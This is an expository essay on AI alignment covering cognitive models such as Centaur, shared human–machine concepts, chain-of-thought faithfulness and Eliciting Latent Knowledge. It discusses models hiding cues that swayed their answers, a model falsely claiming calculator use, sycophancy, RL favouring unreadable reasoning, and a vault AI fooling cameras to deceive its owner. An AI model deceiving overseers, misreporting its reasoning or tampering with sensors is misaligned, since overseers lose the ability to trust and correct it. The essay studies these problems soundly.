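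In 2025, researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another part computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the one.

A good imitator should give that explanation, since it is how people explain addition. The model learned to explain sums from examples of explanations and to do them through whatever adjustments improved its answers, so its explanations need not describe how it does them.

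In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. An aeroplane flies, but not the way a bird does. They accept that no model can match its original in every respect, citing an old remark that the best model of a cat is another cat. How much has to match therefore depends on the model's purpose. A psychologist may want the same mechanism. Someone who wants a machine to pursue a human goal needs only the concepts in that goal to exist somewhere in the machine and people to be able to find them. For example, a machine could have a good concept of a hospital even if it does arithmetic very differently from people.

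### Ten million human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to act like people in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict the choices. They called the result Centaur. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only an added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

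They tested Centaur on participants it had not seen and on experiments that differed increasingly from the training data. The score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the person really chose, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' model of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
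| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, after training on related tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a new participant made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Those models are explicit theories of particular tasks, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison puts these models at a slight disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for all participants. Researchers normally fit such a model to each individual, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

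Centaur predicts people's behavior very well on ordinary tests, but it is less clear what it has learned about them.

### Predicting the next choice and making it

In Binz and colleagues' main test, Centaur is given everything the person has done so far and predicts only the next choice. Suppose a person picks the left-hand button 50 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then picks the right-hand button 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, but a machine that starts with the left-hand button and repeats its own last choice will press that button forever.

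Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices better than plain Llama did. But when it played by itself, with its own choices fed back into the text, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a standard learning formula, not from people, so this is indirect evidence about human behaviour. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made far more errors than people do. That test was not in its training data.

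Findings differ on a third task, the horizon task, in which people choose between two options and explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play this task and found that its average reward was close to people's (54.12 against 52.78), with a similar amount of deliberate exploration. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better option as the turns ran out, and found neither the human pattern nor the effect of having more turns. Both findings can be true, because a player can earn a human-like total while choosing in a way that no human does. A system that will act for people has to choose for itself, so the tests in which Centaur plays unaided matter more here. These tests also show the drift familiar from behavioural cloning.

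### What Centaur pays attention to

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four of the tasks Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. They then replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, which Centaur should have obeyed if it were following instructions. It still predicted the human choices better than the psychologists' models did. When they left only the list of choices, Centaur beat those models on two of the four tasks.

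The likely explanation is that people's earlier choices help predict their later ones, since some people tend to repeat themselves and others alternate. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns, and reports that without the history of choices, Centaur did worse than the psychologists' models on some tasks. These patterns are real, and a predictor is right to use them, but they let it predict a choice with little understanding of what the person was trying to achieve, much as the cloned driver could predict braking from the dashboard light.

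Liu and Ding's evidence has limits. Centaur does use the context, since its predictions got significantly worse on every task when Liu and Ding changed the instructions. They also say their results don't invalidate the general approach. And it is a slightly odd test to tell Centaur to answer J and then show it a long record of a person not doing so, because its job is to predict what that person does next.

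Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to the abstract of *Centaur: A model without a theory*, simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. The general reason, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong*, is that a network like Centaur can learn patterns that theories of human memory rule out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data. They conclude that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

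Orr and colleagues add that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. This overstates how much fine-tuning could adjust, because most of those parameters were fixed beforehand. Fine-tuning added about 105 million parameters, or ten per choice, which is still a lot.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to reproduce Centaur's results with models that had never trained on human choices. On one of Centaur's main tasks, other language models fit human choices almost as well when given only a description of the task's structure. If several quite different systems predict people about equally well, good prediction can't be strong evidence for any particular account of what goes on inside.

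None of this makes Centaur useless to someone who wants a readable model of people. Binz and colleagues used it to build one. In an experiment where participants chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings, they proceeded as follows:

1. They asked a language model to explain the choices in words. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and follow the best expert in a tie.
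2. They wrote this strategy as a formula, which fitted better than the original study's three theories but much worse than Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, it scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.
3. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. In these cases, people had followed the better expert even though the other product had more positive ratings.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula scored 71.7.

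The result is as accurate as Centaur on this task, and anyone can read it. The opaque model was useful because it showed which human choices were predictable, and nobody had to know how it predicted them. But the task is small, with few possible considerations. For a person choosing a career, a formula as accurate as the opaque model might be too long to read.

### Do good learners arrive at the same concepts?

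A machine might reason differently from people but still use the same concepts. In an early essay, Sotala discusses the hypothesis that there is a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that any good learner will tend to find it. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a closely related idea in AI alignment, many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. If this is right, the human concepts that ontology identification looks for in a machine's model of the world are probably there.

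Sotala's main evidence is word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. Systems that learned to tell valid sentences from invalid ones also learned consistent relationships between words, although nobody had trained them to do so. For example, the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

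A second result looks very much like an ontology mapping. Researchers trained embeddings for English and Mandarin together, and required known translations to have similar positions. Translations the researchers hadn't supplied also ended up close together. The two vocabularies seem to have similar shapes, so aligning a few points roughly aligns the rest. If a machine's concepts and a person's were related in this way, a small dictionary of shared examples might be enough to translate the rest.

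People wrote all this text, so the systems may only have recovered the concepts that the writers put into it. Sotala raises this objection and considers it fair. It weakens the case for convergence between learners in general, but it's much less of a problem for a system designed to learn from people, because that system is supposed to recover their concepts.

Sotala also says the stronger claim assumes both that the same organisation is best for brain cells and digital computers and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He doubts the first assumption in its literal form and expects the second to fail for recent skills such as abstract mathematics. A commenter was more confident, pointing out that artificial vision systems and the brain's visual cortex both start by breaking an image into the same kind of oriented edges. But the commenter conceded that one best solution can have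 many equivalent encodings, which matters a great deal for an opaque reasoner because its designers have to read the encoding.

One of Sotala's proposed tests is to compare brain activity with a machine's internal activity for the same concept. Binz and colleagues did something close to this when they used Centaur's internal states to predict brain scans of 94 people performing one of the tasks. Centaur's predictions were consistently better than those from Llama without the fine-tuning. For scans of people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 on average, which was barely significant.

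Da Pelo and colleagues warn that such matches may arise because the model and the person are processing the same task, even if they share no mechanism. They also found that models with no fine-tuning on the task can closely match brain activity. They rightly count this against Centaur. It also fits the hypothesis that different learners converge, although these models had also learned from human text.

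More direct evidence comes from inside language models. The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic also found features that respond to the same meaning in several languages. When the model read a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, it suggested asking about disturbed vision. The researchers found that features for pre-eclampsia were active, though the text never named the condition. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the other likely diagnosis. So the network contains at least some human concepts, and they affect what it does.

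This makes the outlook better than it was for AIXI's programs, which could take any form. But most of the successes involve concepts with clear examples, such as cats, queens and diseases. Human and machine concepts of a clean cup might match for every cup in the training data but differ for a new cup that has bacteria on it.

### Does the written reasoning show the real reasoning?

The commenter on Sotala's essay proposed connecting a machine's internal states to a language network and logging its stream of thought to a text file. Sotala thought this would be difficult because the machine's concepts would keep changing and nobody would have reliable labels for retraining the language network.

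Current reasoning models do produce such a log, a readable "chain of thought" written before the answer. But this text is itself output, which the model learned to write from human text and then from rewards. It isn't a translation of the network's internal states in the commenter's sense.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured one aspect of how well a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the cue had changed the answer, which required more than repeating the cue.

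| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An unusual answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
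| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Reasoning models mentioned the cue's influence much more often than the others did, but in most rows they still left it out more than half the time. Some of those omissions may be correct, because a few of the switches probably had nothing to do with the cue. Models changed 1–5% of their answers for no particular reason, while the cues changed about 10–30%. Chua and Evans also point out that the tasks are artificial.

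Later tests found that models acknowledged hints more often, but often only in their reasoning, which users don't see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence but the answer did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned the hint. The rate of mismatch between reasoning and answer varied widely by model, and was 94.7% in one and 19.6% in another.

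The exact rates depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same kind of behaviour in two ways and got overall rates of honest reasoning of 69.7% and 82.6%. By a cruder keyword count, the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

A hint that a model never mentions can affect its answer in several ways. *Thought Branches* (2025) contrasts a hint that causes an obvious blunder at one point with a hint that slightly biases many sentences, none of which looks wrong by itself. It distinguishes the two by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning to see where the likely answer begins to shift. This tests how each part of the text affects the answer, which seems wiser than relying on the text as the model's account of why it answered as it did. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say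 So* (2026) inserts a reason into the model's reasoning, for example that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because it hates humans, and then checks whether the model acknowledges having followed it.

A model's written reasoning is sometimes accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. But for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. A reader who saw only the two texts would have had trouble telling which one was accurate.

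### What rewards do to human-like reasoning

Imitation at least gives a model some reason to reason like a person on paper, because human text contains human reasoning. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, often with rewards for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. If $x$ is the problem, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, training of this kind increases

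$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\, r(y)$$

The reward $r$ depends only on the answer. Training therefore makes reasoning more likely if it leads to correct answers, whether or not a person would reason that way or could follow it.

Suppose a model reasons in plain English 90% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. In the other 10%, it uses a shorthand that nobody can read and is right 80% of the time. The developer repeatedly retrains the model on only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Each round multiplies the odds of shorthand by $0.8/0.6$, or four thirds. If the success rates stay the same, the model uses shorthand about 53% of the time after eight rounds and 92% after sixteen. A penalty for departing from the original model would slow this shift, but a penalty strong enough to prevent it would also mean fewer correct answers. The same selection applies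 to computation that never appears in the text.

Chua and Evans's results partly contradict this argument about incentives. DeepSeek R1 was trained mainly with rewards for correct answers, yet it described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without that training. Chua and Evans suggest that writing down every relevant consideration helps a model get the answer right, because it reasons poorly about things it hasn't written out. As long as that is true, rewards for correct answers also favour informative reasoning, but a model that could do more of its reasoning without writing it out would lose that incentive.

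Rewarding the text itself can also favour responses that hide what influenced them. Older models were usually trained with a reward model that rated the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans had no access to those reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses to the same question. It rated the responses that concealed the cue higher, apparently because a tidy argument for the wrong answer looks better than an admission of having deferred to a professor. PARED's frozen reward had a similar flaw in favouring length, but extra length is much easier to notice than a missing reason.

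Developers can therefore either leave the reasoning free to change or train it to please a reader, and neither makes it a reliable record of how the model reaches its answers. Each round of reinforcement learning also makes the model imitate people less closely, so Cohen and Hutter's safety argument applies less well.

### Measuring a machine with a theory of people

If neither the network nor its explanations can be taken at face value, the methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour can also be turned on the machine. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical scenario, somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker can choose among eight descriptions, including "not amazing". The model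 gives each description $u$ a probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

where $s$ is the true number of stars and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the better option. The informational term rewards descriptions from which the listener will infer the truth, and the social term rewards those that imply more stars. The presentational term concerns how the speaker comes across, and it depends on a number $\phi$, which is 1 for someone who wants to seem purely informative and 0 for someone who wants to seem purely kind.

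Without the presentational term, the speaker trades information against kindness. Suppose "terrible" gives the listener a 90% chance of inferring one star and implies 1.1 stars on average, while "not amazing" gives a 30% chance and implies 2.2. "Terrible" then scores $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.3 \approx 1.1$ higher on information and 1.1 lower on kindness, so equal weights make the two answers equally likely. With a weight of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness, and $\alpha = 5$, the speaker says "terrible" about three times in four. An observer can infer the weights from many such choices.

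An earlier study fitted the same formula to people. Those asked to be informative had a $\phi$ of 0.49, and those asked to be kind had 0.37. When Murthy and colleagues gave these goals to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, $\phi$ moved in the same directions but much further. By default, versions with a small reasoning budget scored about 0.23 higher on $\phi$ than versions with none, so their responses seemed to put more weight on being informative. Some of these comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

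The weights can also reveal flattery. Murthy and colleagues predicted that a sycophantic speaker would give a high weight to appearing kind and low weights to being informative and actually being kind. They found this pattern in all three families of models when the models were told to make the listener feel good, and a little reasoning made it stronger.

They also followed two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, through training on human or synthetic preferences. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of that training. The choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the choice of preference data or training method. This suggests that later training only partly changes what a model learns from its initial imitation of text.

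This check takes few resources, gives readable results, and works on models whose internals are secret. But it describes a pattern of choices and can't show that the network contains anything like three weights. Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to machines as well as people, so other combinations of goals and planning would fit the same answers. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals in their formula might not be the ones that best describe a language model. The fitting procedure will return weights for information, kindness and appearances even if the machine's choice depended on something people have no word for.

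## What happens when the machine knows things its teachers do not?

A machine with a record of the bus company's decision can forecast that nobody will reach the hospital from the old stop. To use that forecast for the woman's benefit, it has to apply her goal to the states of its own world model. In Taylor's proposal, this is the job of the ontology mapping $\phi$, which translates the machine's states into the person's. She defined it for whole histories, but thought that mapping single states was probably more intuitive and made little difference. For a machine state $s$, the formula is then

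$$U_{AI}(s)=E\big[U_H(\phi(s))\big]=\sum_h \phi(h\mid s)\,U_H(h)$$

where $\phi(h\mid s)$ is the probability that the human state $h$ is the right description of $s$. The value of a machine state is the average value of its possible translations.

### Three states at ten o'clock

Suppose the machine's model has only three possible states for ten o'clock, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The woman would describe her situation at ten as being at the hospital on time (worth 1 to her), being late (0.4) or still waiting at a bus stop (0). The mapping might look like this:

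| Machine's state | On time | Late | Still waiting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.04 |

The machine forecasts that walking to the old stop will certainly lead to state 3, and that taking the train will lead to state 1 with 85% probability and state 2 with 15%. The old stop therefore scores 0.04 and the train about 0.88, so the machine sends her to the station.

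Suppose the mapping wrongly translates state 3 as 95% on time and 5% late. The old stop then scores 0.97, and the machine sends her there even though all its forecasts are correct.

An online essay, *repl s and elk*, describes the same construction with a learned function $F$ from machine states to human states, but notes that it has not yet specified what properties $F$ should have. Specifying them is the difficult part. Even if every machine state gets just one human label, there are $3^3=27$ ways to label three states, and the woman's behaviour doesn't show which is right because she has never heard of state 3.

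De Blanc's method of choosing a mapping could go wrong when the person's model is mistaken. In the woman's model, waiting at the old stop leads to the hospital, while in the machine's model it leads to state 3. A mapping that preserves which outcomes follow from which actions will therefore tend to translate state 3 as "on time". The method also compares sensor reports, which should count against this translation, so the result would depend on how heavily the method weighs each kind of mismatch.

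### Why the translation has to be so good

People can check three rows by hand, but a model with 300 yes-or-no variables has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible states. So $\phi$ has to be a general rule, and people can check it on only a tiny sample of those states.

Taylor's example of autonomy illustrates why she thought the mapping would have to be very powerful. Suppose the woman's model includes a variable for how much control she has over her own life. If the machine manipulates her in some future, the mapping should translate that future into a state with little autonomy, even if she feels free. In the machine's model, the manipulation might consist of showing her certain true sentences in a certain order. Recognising this as a loss of autonomy is much harder than recognising a diamond in a new theory of physics.

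The mapping also has to be reliable because the planner searches for the states with the highest scores. If $\phi$ badly overrates one state in a million, an ordinary sequence of events will almost never reach that state, but a planner with enough options may choose actions that lead to it.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* summarises a very pessimistic view that it attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, AI systems' internal ontologies become more alien as the systems become more powerful, and any translation fails once a system optimises hard enough, unless the objective is natural enough to survive translation into an alien ontology. Researchers have found human concepts in language models, which is some evidence against this view, at least for systems that learned from human text. It is weaker evidence about systems that develop most of their abilities in other ways.

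A planner could also account for its uncertainty about $\phi$. Taylor thought some version of minimax, which picks the plan with the best worst case, might work. If state 3 could be worth either 0.04 or 0.97, a minimax planner counts it as 0.04 and recommends the train. Averaging the candidate utility functions is riskier because the result depends on their scale, which Taylor calls "loudness". A candidate that scores outcomes in the thousands will outweigh one that scores them between 0 and 1. But neither rule helps much if all the candidate mappings are wrong in the same way.

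### The diamond and the camera

If the goal referred only to observations, the machine wouldn't need $\phi$, because, as de Blanc notes, an agent's possible sequences of observations stay the same when its ontology changes. He finds defining goals this way unsatisfactory, since the people who build agents care about more than what the agents observe.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show how such a goal can fail, using the example of a diamond in a high-security vault. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the vault's many defences well enough to stop a clever thief. An AI system does this instead:

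1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcomes look good.
3. Another model learns to predict these judgements.
4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted judgement and carries it out.

People don't have to understand the actions, many of which are too complicated for them to follow. But some sequences of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the resulting videos would look excellent. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show once the picture no longer depends on the room. People would also easily understand that there was tampering if they could get this information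 from the predictor.

They therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can give reliable training answers only in cases they understand, so a weak AI operates the vault during training. It may tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people can easily tell.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator works from the predictor's internal variables. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

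| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief fails | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond, and a photograph hangs crookedly over the lens | No | No |
| Later: the thief takes the diamond, and the camera shows a perfect false picture | No | Yes |

The direct translator serves as $\phi$, while the human simulator repeats whatever mistake the owner would make. If the training labels are all correct, the two give the same answers throughout training and get the same score. Human error can give the simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training videos, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 9,980. If the reporter is a human simulator, the system is again rewarded for plans that fool people.

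A preference for simple reporters might not help. One commenter on a response to Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the direct translator may have to interpret a very large and sophisticated predictor, so a strong simplicity requirement could rule it out. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, but that model doesn't have to grow when the predictor does.

Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions through a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. In their main test case, the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The researchers accept that real systems will be much messier, but argue that a method that works for real systems should also work in this simple case.

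Christiano and colleagues consider ways to collect richer training data and to favour honest reporters during training, and argue that none is sufficient. Their counterexamples only have to describe possible failures, so they don't show that these methods would usually fail. They saw many unexplored approaches and were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022.

The pre-eclampsia features that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a small practical success, since a reporter that read such features would be translating the model's own computation. But the researchers could check that the features made sense by working out the diagnosis themselves, while the vault's owner has no independent way to check a perfect false picture. Asking a model is less reliable than reading its features, since reasoning models often fail to mention cues that changed their answers.

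### Do factual questions depend on values?

Two researchers who responded to *Eliciting latent knowledge* argued that a reporter may need to know a good deal about human values to extend even seemingly factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, to unfamiliar cases.

They define "automated ontology identification" as a method that produces a reporter from a predictor and a set of correctly labelled easy cases. The reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It must also correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

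If the first reporter trained with such a method correctly answers yes in a new case, the designers can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If every later round also adds at least one case, a small set of simple examples will eventually produce an oracle that answers the question correctly in every case. The researchers find this implausible because some of the answers would depend on human values, and the original examples contained only objective facts.

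One researcher gives the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks perfectly healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and soon starves. Nobody would mind if the diamond were mirrored, or if the dog were moved or rotated. But mirroring the dog kills it, so the reporter can't just learn that simple geometric changes don't matter. The researcher argues that the reporter would have to know what people value about dogs to recognize that the mirror-image dog shouldn't count as "healthy". The owner may never have heard of mirror-image molecules and wouldn't think to ask whether the dog can still eat.

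Several commenters thought the argument required too much of the reporter. One suggested the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases. The planner could then look for futures in which the diamond is clearly safe, without anyone having to decide whether a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled is still the same diamond. Another objected that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers but later includes cases where the question's meaning is unclear. A third thought the process might stop at a smaller set of cases that are definitely safe to include, such as logical consequences of the examples.

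The researcher replied that refusing to answer in strange cases would be good, but that recognizing which cases are too strange also seems to require knowledge of human values. Designers could add a rule against mirror images, but it wouldn't cover other changes that nobody had thought of.

The objections seem strong enough to show that ontology identification isn't impossible in general, and the researchers say they have no formal proof of impossibility. The self-extending process is also very sensitive to mistakes. If each round has a 0.1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of at least one after 1,000 rounds is about 63%. A very good but imperfect method therefore wouldn't produce the implausible oracle. The dog example remains a problem for any reporter that must decide by itself when a familiar word no longer means what its owner cares about. A reporter that refuses to answer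 in all unusual cases would avoid this problem, but it would also reject many of the new plans people want the machine to find.

### Finding the teacher

A machine that watches people through a camera, unlike Taylor's learner, first has to work out which parts of its world model represent people and which person it should learn from.

In ordinary imitation learning, the designers avoid this by supplying the recordings themselves, so the cart can copy the steering commands without a concept of the gardener. But if its goal is to do what the gardener would approve of, it matters what "the gardener" refers to, just as it matters whether a goal refers to a diamond or a picture of one. If it means whoever types into a certain keyboard, the cart can satisfy the goal by putting someone more easily pleased at the keyboard. If it means the actual person, the cart has to find that person among the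 unlabelled variables of its model.

The same difficulty affects Arbital's suggestion that a machine could ask its programmers what to do in doubtful cases. The machine has to keep track of its programmers when it changes its model. If it starts to represent people as collections of cells, it has to recognise which collections are the programmers, and decide whether a sleeping programmer or a recording of one can answer for the programmers.

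People also have goals that refer to themselves. Suppose Alice wants good food in her stomach. A robot that simply copies this goal will want good food in its own stomach, or perhaps a full battery. To help Alice, it has to interpret "my stomach" as Alice's stomach. That is easy for a stomach but harder for something like her sense of beauty, which may depend on many details of her mind.

A 2022 proposal is to look for human values directly in a learned world model. If the model predicts people well, it may contain something that corresponds to their goals, and the machine could then pursue those goals instead of inferring them from a separate set of recordings. But this search needs a test for what counts as an agent with goals. If the test is too loose, it will also pick out thermostats, companies, film characters and perhaps the machine itself, and if it is too strict, it may miss real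 people, because they are inconsistent and make mistakes.

Finding the right person still wouldn't tell us what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that even a perfect simulation of the person in the canteen fits the cake lover and the perverse cake hater equally well. Reading the person's thoughts in the model might help if they appeared in a recognisable form, but recognising them is another case of ontology identification. The search could still help find candidates to show to people, who can at least distinguish a person like Alice from a thermostat.

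### Keeping to plans that people can judge

The simplest reply is to give up some of the machine's advantage. If the vault's system uses only actions the owner can follow, the owner has a reasonable chance of noticing a plan that interferes with the camera. A human simulator is then a good enough reporter, because what a person would believe is usually true.

Suppose the best plan the owner can follow stops 90% of thefts. One more complicated plan would stop 99%, while another would stop none but always show the owner a diamond. Restricting the system to plans the owner can follow lowers the share of thefts stopped by nine percentage points, but rules out the fake. For one diamond, that seems a good trade. Christiano and colleagues accept that avoiding incomprehensible plans would avoid the risk, but worry that such plans may be so effective that someone will use them anyway.

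The restriction would be less of a drawback if the machine could explain its plans. Taylor considered letting people examine a plan as a sequence of states in their own ontology. The machine could compute this sequence with the person's world model, which leaves out everything the person doesn't know, or it could use its own model and translate the result, which again requires $\phi$. If people ask questions instead, either the machine has to translate its concepts into ordinary language or people have to be able to understand answers in the machine's terms.

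Keeping to plans people can judge therefore helps with the satisfiability puzzle, but it barely helps the woman at the bus stop, because she can already follow her plan.

### Giving people a better world model

What the woman needs is the new timetable. Christiano's "learning the prior", also known as imitative generalisation, is a way to search for information of this kind. Instead of translating a human goal into the machine's model, it tries to write down what the machine has learned in a form that people can use. Let $z$ be a text that describes how some part of the world works. The machine looks for

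$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the text $z$. The other term measures how well people who accept the text can predict each outcome $y_i$ in the data from the circumstances $x_i$. In practice, models trained to imitate people's judgements would have to supply most of these numbers.

Suppose $z$ is either "the bus still runs" or "the company has withdrawn the bus". The woman gives these 95% and 5%. The data cover ten mornings on which no bus came. If the bus still ran, she would expect a morning without one only 10% of the time. The two texts then score

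$$\ln 0.95+10\ln 0.1\approx -23.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 0.05+10\ln 1\approx -3.0$$

so the machine shows her the second text. She can now judge for herself that the train is better. Nobody has had to find "hospital" or "bus" in the machine's model, because the text uses her own words.

Learning the prior also lets people decide how to handle unfamiliar cases by reasoning from $z$, whereas an ordinary network trained on familiar examples generalises in whatever way its training favours. In the vault, $z$ might be a manual on cameras and how thieves can fool them, and people who studied it might recognise tampering they would otherwise miss.

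The approach depends on a readable text being nearly as good as the machine's own model. Some of what a large network learns may be millions of small regularities with no short description. A text that included them all would be too long for one person to read, though many copies of an imitator could divide it up, as in Christiano's amplification. If the unreadable model still forecasts better, people will have a reason to prefer it.

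A powerful search might also find texts that are more persuasive than true. The data limit this for claims about things people can observe. But "the camera always shows the room" and "the camera shows the room unless someone fools it in a certain way" predict the same videos until someone uses the trick. If nothing else in the data distinguishes the two, the choice depends on which text people find more plausible, and many would probably choose the simpler one.

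The readable formula that Binz and colleagues built with Centaur's help is a small practical example of the same idea. They could understand every consideration in the formula once they noticed it, but people may not be able to understand everything a superhuman predictor learns about physics or economics.

### Using the predictions but not the representations

Taylor later preferred to use the machine's predictions without its internal representation. For example, the machine could give the woman a forecast that if she waits at the old stop, she will still be standing there at ten. She understands that forecast, and the designers can check similar ones against what happens.

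This approach can fail, as the vault example shows. The vault's system already uses only the predictor's output, as videos that people judge, and it fails when the videos leave out something people care about. The bus stop example is easier because the woman will notice for herself that no bus has come, and nothing in the plan hides this from her.

People could ask for more kinds of prediction, such as what a jeweller will report after testing the stone tomorrow, or whether the dog will gain or lose weight over the next month. They can ask these questions without access to the predictor's internal variables, and the answer to the second would reveal that the mirror-image dog was starving even if nobody understood why. Asking about later effects helps because a mistake that people can't see today often has consequences they can eventually observe.

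Extra observations help less against a plan that interferes with them. Suppose the vault has four cameras, and a randomly chosen plan has a one in a hundred chance of fooling any particular camera. If the failures were independent, the plan would have a one in a hundred million chance of fooling all four. But a planner that searches for good-looking videos doesn't choose at random, and a single plan that takes over the cable to the owner's screen could fool all the cameras together. Christiano and colleagues consider extra sensors worthwhile but don't want to rely on them. They worry that sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat the sensors, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

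Surprise inspections would be harder to cheat. The designers could ask the predictor what a jeweller would find if one arrived unannounced, then sometimes send one to check. The system might still swap the diamond for a fake good enough to deceive the jeweller, so people have to choose tests that are harder to fake than to pass honestly. They can often do this for a diamond, because they know what a diamond is and can measure its properties. For autonomy, they would need a test that can tell whether a woman changed her own mind or the machine changed it for her, and she may give the same answers either way.
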